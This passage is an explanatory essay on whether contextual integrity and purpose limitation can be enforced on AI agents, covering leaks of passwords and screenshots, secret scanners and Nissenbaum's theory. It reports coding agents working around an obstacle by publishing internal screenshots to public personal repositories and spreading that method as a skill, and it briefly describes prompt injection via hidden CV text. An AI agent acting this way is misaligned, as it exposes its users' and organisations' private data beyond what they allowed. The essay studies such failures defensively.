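# Contextual integrity and purpose limitation as enforceable information-flow rules for AI agents

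## How agents carry information from one setting to another

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to read data and act on the world. People give agents access to their email, calendars, source code and cloud accounts, and ask them to write messages, documents and programs. The same agent therefore reads in one setting and writes in another, and it occasionally includes information from the first setting in what it writes for the second, where that information does not belong.

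Two older standards deal with such flows. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, holds that information should move according to the norms of the social context it came from, such as a clinic, a workplace or a friendship. Purpose limitation, a principle of data protection law, ties the use of personal data to the purposes for which an organisation collected it. Both standards address people and institutions, and whether software can enforce either on an agent depends a good deal on how agents work.

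### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, carries information forward, and most agents share the basic pattern. When the user types a request, a program around the model, often called the harness, combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that prints a file. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text, and sends everything back to the model. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces an answer. When the user writes again, the harness sends the earlier messages and tool results along with the new request.

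A model's context window is the text available to it when it produces its next output. Each model has a maximum window size, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Below that limit, nothing drops out automatically, so a file that the agent opened at step three is still there in full at step forty.

The model only produces text, so it cannot send an email or change a file on its own. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the application executes or refuses each tool call the model requests. Ordinary software can therefore check a request before the application acts on it, and most proposals for enforcing rules on agents do their checking at this point.

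Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that language models use the transformer architecture, which lets every token attend to every other token across the context window. Anything the agent has read can therefore influence anything it later writes. Most of what it reads will have no visible effect, and a model that has seen a password will usually not repeat it. But an observer cannot tell from a sentence of output which earlier inputs shaped it. Costa and colleagues take a cautious approach in their own system and treat each response as derived from everything in the model's context.

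During long tasks, the text eventually outgrows the context window, and harnesses compact it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, summarises the history and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. The summary keeps architectural decisions and unresolved bugs but drops redundant tool output. Because information is kept if it is useful for the task, a working password may be kept too. In Codex, according to Bolin, the shortened history includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation so far. A monitor that searches the readable text for a secret would not detect one inside that item.

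Information can also carry over from one conversation to later ones. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes between what is in a model's fixed weights, what is in its context window, and what the product stores outside the model (logs, profiles, documents) and selectively adds to later prompts. Many of the privacy risks come from this external storage. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep memories across sessions, and *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when models should forget, cites evidence that these systems usually add a fixed set of memories to the context window at the start of each conversation. A remark someone made in March while asking about medication can therefore be in the context window in June when the model drafts a cover letter. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) compares this to context collapse, the merging of previously separate audiences,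 except that here the merging happens over time.

Agents also pass information to each other. One agent may have another read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. The summary then enters the first agent's context window without the document it came from.

### A password and an illness

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a test that fails because it cannot connect to a database. The agent finds the database password in a settings file on the developer's machine and uses it to connect, and the test passes. To make the repair last, the agent writes the connection details, including the password, into the test's configuration file and reports that it has finished.

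Programmers keep code in a repository under version control, usually with Git, a program that records successive snapshots of a project. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* distinguishes tracked files, roughly those that were in the last snapshot or that someone has marked for the next one, from untracked files, which Git leaves out until someone adds them. The problem arose because the settings file was untracked but the configuration file was tracked. Anyone who can read a repository can read its tracked files, and anyone can read a public repository.

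Git's safeguard against including the wrong thing works on whole files, so it doesn't catch a string, such as a password, that moves from one file to another. A common option even puts every changed tracked file into the next snapshot without the developer naming any of them. Because Git keeps old snapshots, a password deleted a day later is still readable in the history.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a similar case. A long conversation begins with a task that properly requires credentials, such as debugging a database connection. A later task calls for a document with the database host and an address, and the agent includes the live credentials because they are still in its context window. In related tests, one agent reviews a full configuration, as it should, and puts the result into a store it shares with other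 agents.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to draft a status update for a manager. The assistant searches the inbox, calendar and to-do list for the week's work and finds an email from the employee's doctor about an illness. The draft accurately explains that a report is late because the employee has started treatment.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) begins with almost the same request. Each test scenario contains items the output must include and items it must leave out, and the agent can see both. Keeping the agent out of the inbox would prevent the leak, but it would also prevent the agent from writing the status update. Goel and Gurevych count refusals separately because an agent that refuses to write anything leaks nothing but also fails to do the task.

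In both cases, the agent had permission to read the information and needed most of it. The problem arose when it carried the information into another setting.

### Five parameters of a flow

Comparing the two halves requires a way to describe a flow of information. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, uses five parameters. The first two are the sender and the recipient. The third is the data subject, the person the information is about. The fourth is the information type, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a salary. The fifth is the transmission principle, the condition under which the information flows, such as consent, confidentiality, a legal requirement or payment.

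| Parameter | The doctor's email | The status update | The password in the settings file | The password in the tracked file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The doctor | The employee, through the assistant | The developer | The developer, through the coding agent |
| Recipient | The employee | The manager | The coding agent | Everyone who can read the repository |
| Data subject | The employee | The employee | No obvious one | No obvious one |
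| Information type | Health | Health | Credential | Credential |
| Transmission principle | Medical confidence | None that the employee chose | Use on this machine, to reach the database | None beyond access to the repository |

The email and the update have the same data subject and information type, but different recipients and transmission principles. A rule that blocked all health information would block the doctor's email too. If the employee had agreed that the manager should know, the same sentence in the update would be fine. Nissenbaum wants all five parameters specified because she considers a description with one missing ambiguous. She allows shortcuts in closed settings; for example, hospital software can usually assume that the data subject is the patient.

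A database password fits less well because it is not about anyone. One could name its subject as the developer who holds it, the company that owns the database, or the customers whose records it protects. A leak would probably hurt the customers most, but the password reveals nothing about them until somebody uses it. It seems more natural to call the rule that credentials stay with the systems that need them a security norm, which happens to have much the same form as a privacy norm. The other four parameters still apply, but a theory that explains why the illness should not reach the manager does not automatically explain why the password should not reach the repository.

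### Accident and attack

Much of the research on agent security concerns a different danger, prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. David C attributes the weakness to the models themselves, which do not inherently distinguish data from instructions and predict the next token from all the text so far. Planted text can instruct an agent to do more than give a good score, such as hand over the contents of the mailbox.

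In the developer's and the employee's cases, no attacker planted anything, and the agent was trying to help. Costa and colleagues, who focus mainly on attackers, note that models make mistakes with similar consequences even when all the data are trustworthy. Accidental transfers of information are harder to notice than attacks because there is no suspicious instruction to find.

The two dangers share only some defences. A rule that an agent may take consequential actions only on the basis of trusted material would stop many planted instructions, but it would not protect the password, because every file the coding agent read was the developer's own and so trusted. A rule about who may receive which information applies in both situations.

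Accidental leaks are easier to catch in one respect, since nobody is trying to get around the filter. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. A coding agent that copies a password has no reason to disguise it, and the password only works if every character is right, so a plain text search has a fair chance of finding it. The illness is harder to detect because "started treatment" need not share a word with the doctor's email. Goel and Gurevych had this problem when scoring their tests, and added a language model as a judge to catch the paraphrases that string matching missed.

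### Rules and machinery

The best-known wording of purpose limitation is in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not process them further in a manner incompatible with those purposes. A doctor writing about treatment and a manager interested in a late report have plainly different purposes, but deciding whether those purposes are incompatible takes more argument. The principle covers only personal data, so it is again unclear whether it covers the password.

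Information-flow control, a technique from computer security, attaches labels to data, carries them along as software processes the data, and blocks outputs that the labels forbid. Taint tracking is the part that marks everything derived from a labelled source. If the doctor's email carried a label naming the employee as its only permitted reader, the draft would inherit the label and the software would block it from being sent to the manager. But when a language model writes the draft, the cautious approach is to treat every output as derived from every input, so the draft would get the label even if it never mentioned the illness.

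Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects stored or outgoing content for sensitive data and blocks or reports what it finds. It needs no record of where the content came from, which makes it much easier to add to an existing system. However, it can only catch leaks in the content it inspects. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) observes that repository scanners examine stored files, while an agent can also leak data through temporary output that is never saved.

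For any of these to govern an agent, we need to know whether anyone can state the norm precisely, whether a machine can check it, and who supplies the facts and labels that the check needs. It is easy to mistake a good answer to one of these questions for an answer to all three.

The norm for the password is that the value in this settings file must not appear in any tracked file, which a machine can check by comparing strings. Someone still has to label the file, or the line in it, that holds the password. The fact that the developer kept the file untracked is only weak evidence that it is secret, because developers also tell Git to ignore log files, temporary files and build products, mostly to avoid clutter. Liu and Kuhn (2010), in *Data Loss Prevention*, gave organisations much the same advice, which was to understand what sensitive data they hold and how they control them.

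A rule about the illness is harder to write and enforce. "Do not tell the manager about health matters" is wrong if the employee is asking for sick leave or if the manager has known for months. A checker would have to detect a diagnosis in a paraphrase. It would also need information about whether this address belongs to the manager, whether the sender of that email is a doctor, and what the employee has already agreed to share. The email may contain none of this. The employee could supply it, but asked for an assistant partly to avoid having to explain such things.

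## Leaks found in public repositories and what scanners catch

Leaks into tracked files leave evidence that anyone can find by searching public repositories. Two security companies did this in the autumn of 2026. Apiiro found passwords and keys in a settings file that a coding agent writes, and Glow found screenshots that agents had published for code reviews. Both companies sell security products and gain from alarming numbers, but they explained how the information got out, in enough detail to work out which safeguards could have stopped it.

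### Passwords in saved approvals

Claude Code asks the user before it runs most shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. One possible answer is "Yes, and don't ask again". The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) gives a detailed account of how a password can get from that answer into a public file:

1. The agent proposes a command that contains a password. In an example from KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026), a developer asks for a quick look at a test database, and the agent puts the password from the project's configuration into the command.
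2. The developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", and Claude Code saves a rule in a file named `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. Some rules are patterns that cover a family of commands. Others are the exact command, with the password in plain text.
3. Claude Code has a safeguard against publishing the file. On creating it inside a repository, the program also enters it on the user's personal ignore list, so that Git skips it in all projects on that computer.
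4. The ignore list stays on that computer. It gives no protection to a copy of the project on another machine, and it has no effect on a file that Git already tracks.
5. The developer or the agent commits the project, which means recording a new snapshot, and uploads it to a public repository with the settings file inside.

A more careful model could help at the first step by writing a command that reads the password from somewhere else instead of including it. But the harness copies the command into the file, and Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic's latest models at the time. A check on the model's tool calls would probably miss the copying because the harness itself saves the rule. The check could still catch the password at step five if the agent runs the commit. According to KIberblick, Apiiro compared 16 coding agents, and only Claude Code wrote complete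 approved commands into a project file by default.

Press accounts disagree about the counts. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 secrets in these files and another 1,160 elsewhere, which would make 2,282. However, 1,122 is a number of files, as Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 011*, makes clear. Those files held 1,379 different secrets, and adding the other 1,160 gives Apiiro's total of 2,539, in 1,994 repositories. The Hacker News and IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) give this breakdown:

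| Where Apiiro looked | Files searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 104,185, in 103,617 repositories | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 files |
| Older versions of that file in Git's history | No figure | 734 further secrets in 509 repositories |
| The shared settings file, which teams commit on purpose | 76,011 | Secrets in 298 files |
| All of these, plus saved agent transcripts and similar files | No figure | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories |

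Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it matched a known key format, or if it was a password or token next to the address of a public server. An AI reviewer also had to classify the value as a secret. The method leaves out passwords for machines not on the public internet, and it can include passwords that stopped working long ago, because Apiiro did not try any of the secrets it found. One organisation it notified confirmed that its key had been live.

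More than a third of the 1,379 secrets give direct access to a database. They include 379 database passwords, one of which was the owner password for a database of medical records. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days. After the owner deletes the file, it remains in Git's old snapshots and in forks, which are other users' copies of the repository. Apiiro found the same secrets in 211 forks of 74 repositories.

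The risk grows with use. KIberblick reports that one in ten settings files over 8 kilobytes held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. A long file mostly records many approvals, and each click on "don't ask again" adds another chance of saving a password.

Lakera, another security company, had already found the same settings file on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, as described in its *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*. Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428 of them, according to bdtechtalks, in *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*. It found live credentials in 33 of the files, or about one in 13, while Apiiro's rate was about one in 93. The two companies looked at different kinds of project and may have counted differently, so neither rate should be taken as a fixed property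 of the agent.

Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) quotes a reply that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, posted in an online discussion. Cherny wrote that Claude Code had not historically removed secrets from what it saves and that Anthropic was looking into prevention. Cherny also argued that people must have created and committed these files by hand, since Claude Code adds any such file it creates to an ignore list.

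Apiiro's evidence does not fit that explanation well. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced, a commit naming Claude as co-author had changed the file. The agent may not have chosen to include the file, since a developer may have told it to commit everything. But the gaps in the ignore list are enough to explain how a file that Claude Code created could end up in a repository.

Cherny recommended auto mode, which doesn't use hand-kept lists of permitted commands, and the secret scanning that GitHub and similar sites offer. When a reader pointed out that auto mode can also stop to ask about a sensitive command, Cherny answered "good catch". Anthropic plans to try out a fix in auto mode and some basic secret scanning, but IT Post found no release date. Users had reported the problem in August 2025, and a bot closed that report in January 2026 after 60 days without activity.

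### Screenshots in personal accounts

The agents took more initiative in the leaks in Glow's study. Developers often ask a coding agent to show that a change to a program's appearance worked, and reviewers want before-and-after screenshots. On GitHub, the review takes place on the page of a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into a project. People can upload images there through a web browser, but coding agents work from the command line, where they found no way to do it.

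Many agents got around this by putting the images in a public repository and linking to them from the private review. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to do a routine check of a fix to a billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots there that showed a utility company's billing records.

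Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model. The researchers asked the agent to change the colour of a header in a private Minesweeper project and show the result. The agent reasoned that if it stored the pictures in the private repository, reviewers would see broken images, because GitHub's image service fetches images without logging in. It also believed that it had to keep everything except one web page out of the project. A new public repository met both requirements but broke a third, apparently unwritten one, that only the reviewers should see the pictures.

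In 93% of the cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a company that monitors only its official GitHub account would not find them. At the manufacturer, the agent ran on the employee's laptop and published the images outside the company's account. They were still online when Glow contacted the company.

Not all of the 13,000 images are evidence that an agent chose to publish them. Developers at around a third of the affected organisations were running gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large organisations the agent had found the tool by itself, but elsewhere a developer may have installed it without realising that the images were public. Outsiders cannot easily tell these cases apart because Glow did not name the organisations, as Markovic (2026) notes in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots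 to public GitHub repos*.

The workaround could also spread from one agent to others. At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began to publish screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a set of instructions that an agent can load. They then uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with descriptions of features that were weeks or months from release.

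### Skills and instruction files

Many skills come from strangers through public marketplaces, and some include programs that handle passwords or keys. *Credential Leakage in LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined about 17,000 skills and found credential leaks in 520. Some skill developers were malicious, but debugging messages were the most common cause. A programmer who wants to know why a connection fails may have the program print its settings, including the key. Ordinarily the message appears on the programmer's own screen, but when an agent runs the program, the message and the key go into the agent's context window.

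The researchers in that study found about three quarters of the problems only by examining a skill's code together with its written instructions. A scanner that searches the code for keys will often find nothing, because the code contains only the name of a variable, whose value appears when the program runs.

Keys can also enter the context window through the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of every session. These files are meant for project conventions, such as how to run the tests, but Radware's *The New .env* reports that they increasingly contain live keys too. Radware repeatedly found a note on how to fix an invalid-key error. The note is useful to the agent, but it exposes the key to the model in every session, whatever the task. A design that keeps secrets out of the model altogether would avoid this.

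### Counts without a denominator

GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, publishes the best-known yearly count. Its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits, an increase of 34%. The count depends on what GitGuardian's detector treats as a secret, and it covers only public code. GitGuardian found that internal repositories were six times more likely to contain secrets than public ones.

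In the same report, commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets at twice the baseline rate. HackerNoobTips' *AI Coding Tools Are Doubling Secret Leak Rates*, a secondary account, gives the rates as 3.2% and 1.5%. The agent may not be the cause of the difference. The baseline covers all public commits, including agent-assisted ones, so it doesn't measure people working alone. And if people use Claude Code for larger changes or for newer projects with more services to connect, their commits would contain more secrets even if the agent were as careful as a person. GitGuardian stresses the role of developers, who still decide what to accept and upload.

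To calculate a leak rate per agent task, we would need to know how many tasks gave an agent access to a secret or a private image, and in how many of those the secret or image ended up somewhere it should not be. Neither Apiiro nor Glow could know the first number. Apiiro's 1.1% is a share of published settings files, which should not have been public. Most users' settings files presumably never left their computers, and a single file can hold many months of approvals. Glow's images lack even a partial denominator, because nobody counted how often agents handled a request for screenshots properly.

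People have long committed passwords to public repositories, and the incidents here do not establish that agents do it more often. Testing that would require giving people and agents similar tasks with the same access to secrets. However, the incidents do show that agents and their harnesses have created new places where secrets can end up, and safeguards that check only the old places will miss them.

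### How scanners recognise a secret

Secret scanners are a specialised kind of data loss prevention software. Most begin by matching patterns, which works well for keys in a known format. Many online services issue keys with a fixed prefix and length, and a scanner can search for these with a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings. According to IT Post, 636 of Apiiro's 1,379 secrets were of this type, and the other 743 were passwords and tokens for public servers.

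A password that somebody made up has no fixed format. Scanners can look for words that usually come before one, such as "password" followed by an equals sign, or they can test whether a string looks random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the fraction of the string's characters that are c, and the sum runs over the distinct characters. The word "password" has eight letters and only the s repeats, so its entropy is 2.75 bits. A long random key has higher entropy because it has more distinct characters and repeats them less. The scanner reports strings whose entropy is above a threshold.

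The entropy test can miss short passwords because a string of n characters cannot have an entropy above log₂ n bits. Early versions of the scanner TruffleHog used a threshold of 4.5 bits for one class of strings, which no string shorter than 23 characters can reach. Even a random 16-character password has at most 4 bits. Lowering the threshold catches more passwords, but it also flags more harmless strings that look random, such as Git commit identifiers.

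A scanner can remove many false alarms with a validity check, which tests whether the service that issued a key accepts it. For a database password, this means trying to log in to somebody's database, which an outside researcher may have no right to do. An old leak can remain dangerous for years. SC Media reports that 64% of the secrets GitGuardian found exposed in 2022 were still active in 2025. Of the 33,185 different secrets that GitGuardian found in a collection attackers had taken from developers' machines in late 2025, only 3,760 still worked.

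A scanner that runs on the developer's computer before each commit can stop a secret from entering the history. But Git does not copy such checks along with a repository, so each person has to set them up on each machine, as with Claude Code's ignore list. A hosting site can instead scan uploads and refuse any that contain a secret. That protects everyone who uses the site, but only against secrets the scanner can recognise.

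Documents and emails often need a different method, because a confidential plan may not contain any string worth searching for. Organisations can attach a label such as "Confidential" and have software block certain uses of whatever carries it. The software then doesn't have to understand the text, but it must check for the label everywhere. BleepingComputer reported in *Microsoft says bug causes Copilot to summarize confidential emails* (2026) that in early 2026 Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, had been summarising labelled emails although customers had set policies to prevent this. A fault in the code let the assistant pick up labelled messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

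Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That may well be true, since Copilot was summarising users' own mail. But employees usually ask for a summary so they can use it somewhere, and the summary is new text that may not carry the original label. Taint tracking would address this by passing the label on to whatever the assistant writes.

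### Accuracy and false alarms

A scanner's precision is the share of its alarms that are real secrets, and its recall is the share of real secrets that it finds. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023) tested nine scanners on strings from 818 public repositories, after people had checked by hand which strings were secrets. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, at 75%. Gitleaks was second at 46%, so more than half of its alarms were false, and a commercial tool was third at 25%. Gitleaks had the highest recall, at 88%, followed by SpectralOps at 67% and TruffleHog at 52%.

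The researchers traced the false alarms mainly to overly general patterns and poor entropy tests. The tools missed secrets because their patterns were faulty, they skipped some file types, or their rule sets were too small.

Apiiro ran two of these scanners on its 1,122 files. IT Post reports that Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and neither flagged the remaining 215. Gitleaks found about half, compared with 88% in the earlier test. Many of the missed passwords were in the middle of a command, after an option such as `sshpass -p`, where they look like ordinary words. A scanner can evidently do well on secrets in source code and much worse on the same secrets in a file written by an agent's harness.

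Together the two scanners flagged 907 files, or 81%, and only 300 of those were flagged by both, so running a second scanner would help a good deal. IT Post's heading for these results, that scanners find only about half, applies to each tool alone. The comparison somewhat favours Apiiro because the test used only files in which its own method had found something, so any secrets it missed don't count against it. The test also doesn't measure false alarms, because every file contained a secret by Apiiro's definition.

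Because most files are harmless, a scanner can raise more false alarms than correct ones. If about 1.1% of 10,000 settings files contain a secret, as in Apiiro's search, then 110 files have a secret and 9,890 do not. A scanner that finds 88% of the secrets and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless files (an assumed rate) would raise about 97 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 84% of its alarms would be false.

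The scanner in this example is accurate, but it checks ninety harmless files for every dangerous one. For even half of its alarms to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than 1% of the harmless files. Leaks are probably rarer in the ordinary output of agents than in these files, which would make the proportion of false alarms higher still. A precision figure from one collection therefore does not apply to another with a different share of secrets.

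A person who reviews alarms once a week can tolerate some false ones, but a scanner that wrongly blocks one tool call in twenty would make an agent useless for long tasks. The developer would soon switch the scanner off or approve everything, as people do with permission prompts. Validity checks reduce false alarms for keys but not for health information or unreleased designs, because no service can confirm that a sentence is confidential.

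### The incidents against the methods

The methods have different weaknesses, and some of the leaks would get past all of them. The last row covers the earlier example, in which an assistant tells a manager about an employee's illness.

| Leak | Patterns and entropy | Validity check | Document label | Scan before commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A service's key in a saved command | Finds most known formats | Can confirm the key | Usually no label | Can stop it on a machine that has the scan |
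| A database password in a saved command | Often miss it | Requires logging in to the database | Usually no label | Stops only what the patterns find |
| A screenshot in a personal public repository | Find no text | Nothing to test | Usually no label | Finds no text |
| A key that a skill prints | Find it only in the output | Can confirm the key | Usually no label | Too late for the context window |
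| A labelled email in an assistant's summary | Miss most of it | Nothing to test | Works if the software applies it | No commit takes place |
| An illness in a status update | Miss a paraphrase | Nothing to test | Works if the draft inherits it | No commit takes place |

The saved password is the easiest of these leaks to prevent because it is an exact string in a file with a known name, and the harness could check each command before saving it. Claude Code could also save only a command's pattern, without the values. Nobody has to decide whether the flow is appropriate, since a password hardly ever belongs in a public settings file.

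Screenshots are harder to scan. Software can extract the text from an image and search it for keys or account numbers, but a picture of an unreleased feature may contain no sensitive string. The flow was wrong because the repository was public. Before an agent uploads anything from a private project, software could therefore check whether the destination is open to people who cannot see that project. This check would not need to interpret the image, but it would have to run on the employee's computer because the company does not control the employee's personal account.

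Giving agents an approved way to do the job would also help. The agents in Glow's study worked around an obstacle, and agents may work around a new prohibition too. A private place for review images would have removed the reason to look for a workaround in the study.

Both the content and the recipient of the status update matter, but a content scanner checks only the content. Shvartzshnaider, Pavlinovic and colleagues, including Nissenbaum (2019), tried to address this with *VACCINE*, a system that uses contextual integrity to check emails for leaks. They objected that existing products analyse the form of a message and ignore the relationship between its sender and recipient.

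VACCINE first uses language-processing software to turn the text of an email into a description of an information flow, based on the parameters of contextual integrity. A second program then compares the flow with a policy. The people in charge write the policy in a formal language, and the system translates it into executable rules. A policy can also refer to earlier events. For example, it can allow a message only if the person concerned has already given permission. Ordinary pattern matching cannot express this condition because the permission is in a different message.

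VACCINE tested its leak detector on emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and reported better precision than existing methods. This is good evidence that a leak detector can use more than the content of a message. It is weaker evidence about agents, because they combine and paraphrase material from many sources, while the test used emails that people had written to each other.

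This two-stage system can fail if the first stage misreads a paraphrase or misidentifies the recipient, because the second stage will then apply the policy correctly to a wrong description. Current language models are much better at reading paraphrases than the software of 2019, but identifying the recipient still depends on someone keeping an up-to-date record of who people are.

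## What contextual integrity requires and how far it can be written in logic

VACCINE could check an email against a policy because people had already written the policy. Contextual integrity is a theory of what such a policy should contain and when a change to it is justified. Part of the theory can be written as logical formulas, which a computer can check against a record of messages.

The theory began with the problem of public surveillance. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) discussed shopper cards and closed-circuit television, which often collect facts that other people could have seen anyway. Many people object to this, but they would have no grounds to if privacy protected only private facts. Nissenbaum drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who had argued that different spheres of social life distribute goods by different principles. On her account,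 the principles for distributing information also differ between a clinic, a shop and a friendship.

### Secrecy and control

Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, so a patient loses none by describing symptoms to a doctor. If privacy meant secrecy, the patient would lose some with every symptom described. Nissenbaum argues in the 2019 article that defining privacy as secrecy sets it against almost everything useful, which is why people talk of trading it for security or convenience. Under her definition, a taxpayer who files a return loses no privacy either. Nissenbaum (2016), in *At the Intersection of Ethics and Technology*, quotes Andrew Mellon, the US Treasury Secretary, who said in 1925 that most taxpayers report their income honestly because they know that the information "stops with the government".

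A second common view equates privacy with control over information about oneself. In practice, this usually means a company publishes a policy and people click to accept it. Nissenbaum (2011) argued in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that clearer policies would not fix this arrangement, because it assumes that people can understand every relevant fact at the moment they agree. An employee who connects an inbox to an assistant has the same difficulty, because they agree once, before anyone knows which emails the assistant will find or what it will write with them.

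Consent is also only one transmission principle among many. The tax authority does not need it, and a doctor may have to report an infectious disease against the patient's wishes. People also care about more than consent. Nissenbaum observes that when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data about Facebook users, people were outraged by who had received the data as well as by the lack of consent.

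### Norms and the first verdict

A context in this theory has roles, activities, purposes and norms. Healthcare, for example, has physicians and patients, examinations and treatments, and purposes such as curing disease and relieving pain. Nissenbaum prefers the word "norm" to "rule" because norms can be unwritten, approximate or purely local.

The 2004 article distinguished two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness cover what people may reveal in a context. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) explains that it is appropriate to share one's physical condition in a medical context, but not one's salary. Norms of distribution cover how the information may move, such as in confidence or only where someone needs it. The later version of the theory, with its five parameters, can express both kinds in a single statement.

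Some contexts have much more precise norms than others. Nissenbaum names voting stations, courtrooms and church services as contexts that are spelled out in great detail, in a passage of *Privacy in Context* (2009) reproduced by the research-network consortium Internet2. The norms of friendship are vaguer. A sample norm in her 2016 slides forbids sharing a friend's confidences with others, "except, perhaps, with one's spouse". People can follow this norm without deciding exactly when the exception applies, but a programmer would have to specify it.

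To judge a new practice, an evaluator first describes its flows by the five parameters and compares them with what existing norms lead people to expect. A street camera, for example, changes the transmission principle even if any passer-by can see the same things, because people on a street can see who is looking at them but not who is watching through a camera. Such a mismatch counts against the practice. In Nissenbaum's hypothetical example, the US Census Bureau gives its raw data to the immigration service, which the theory would treat as a violation on the face of it.

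### Interests, values and the ends of a context

The first verdict is provisional, because rejecting every departure from existing norms would also rule out beneficial new practices and leave no way to criticise a bad old norm. Nissenbaum therefore adds a second step, in which the evaluator compares the new practice with the old one. This means considering who gains and who loses, how the new practice affects ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom of thought, and whether it serves the purposes of the context.

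Whether a flow is appropriate can depend on the purposes of its context. Suppose employers want access to medical records so that they can hire healthy people. Weighing only the patients' fear of discrimination against the employers' savings could favor either side. But patients who expect their records to reach an employer may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's, so the flow would undermine healthcare. The same reasoning can support passing information on infections to public health officials against a patient's wishes, because this too serves the purposes of healthcare.

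The assistant's status update raises similar questions. The employee may want to keep the treatment private, and the manager may want to plan for absences. If assistants regularly passed on information from doctors' emails, patients might also stop writing frankly to their doctors. None of this appears in the draft or its recipient list. A rule engine, meaning a program that applies stored rules to stored facts, can compare a flow with a norm, but it cannot work out how patients would react or how much their reaction should matter. A language model could write a plausible, perhaps good, evaluation, but someone would still have to decide whether to accept it, because the theory does not rank the values.

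Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, considers this lack of a ranking a serious defect. Diamantis imagines a neutral judge deciding between a company and a person whose data it collected. The judge must weigh freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and other values whose meanings are disputed, and contextual integrity does not even settle whether the goals of the context matter more than general social values. Under a theory based on consent, some violations are at least clear, such as a company's failure to disclose what it did. Diamantis does not claim that any rival theory is better overall.

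This objection is weaker for software if people do the evaluation in advance and write down the result. A company could decide once that assistants may not give managers health information without consent, and the software would then apply that norm thousands of times. The objection is much stronger against a system that has to weigh all the values again at every tool call.

Another objection is that the theory is too conservative because it presumes in favour of entrenched norms. Nissenbaum accepts that it is conservative but defends the presumption, arguing that an established norm usually reflects a settled compromise between many interests. Critical theorists may reply that norms become established because they suit the powerful. Nissenbaum hopes the second step will expose such cases. Diamantis doubts it will, because a questionable data practice that survives a legal challenge can become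 part of the background against which people judge the next one.

The risk seems real for agents, because their default behaviour affects many people at once. If assistants routinely gave the reason for every delay, managers might come to expect it, and an employee who withheld it would stand out. Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, whom Diamantis cites, argued in 2020 that an analysis based on norms can miss the concerns of vulnerable people. An example would be someone with a stigmatised illness in an office where most people talk freely about their ailments.

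Technical work has mostly left out the second step. *Contextual Integrity through the Lens of Computer Science* (Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum, 2017) surveyed computer science papers that used the theory and found none that based its technical contribution on the normative part. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) found something similar in human-computer interaction research, which mainly uses surveys and other quantitative methods to identify appropriate flows and rarely evaluates them with the full framework.

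### The logic of 2006

In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, expressed part of the theory in temporal logic, which has operators for the past and the future. The logic covers norms and how to check flows against them, but it takes the norms as given and leaves out the theory's moral evaluation.

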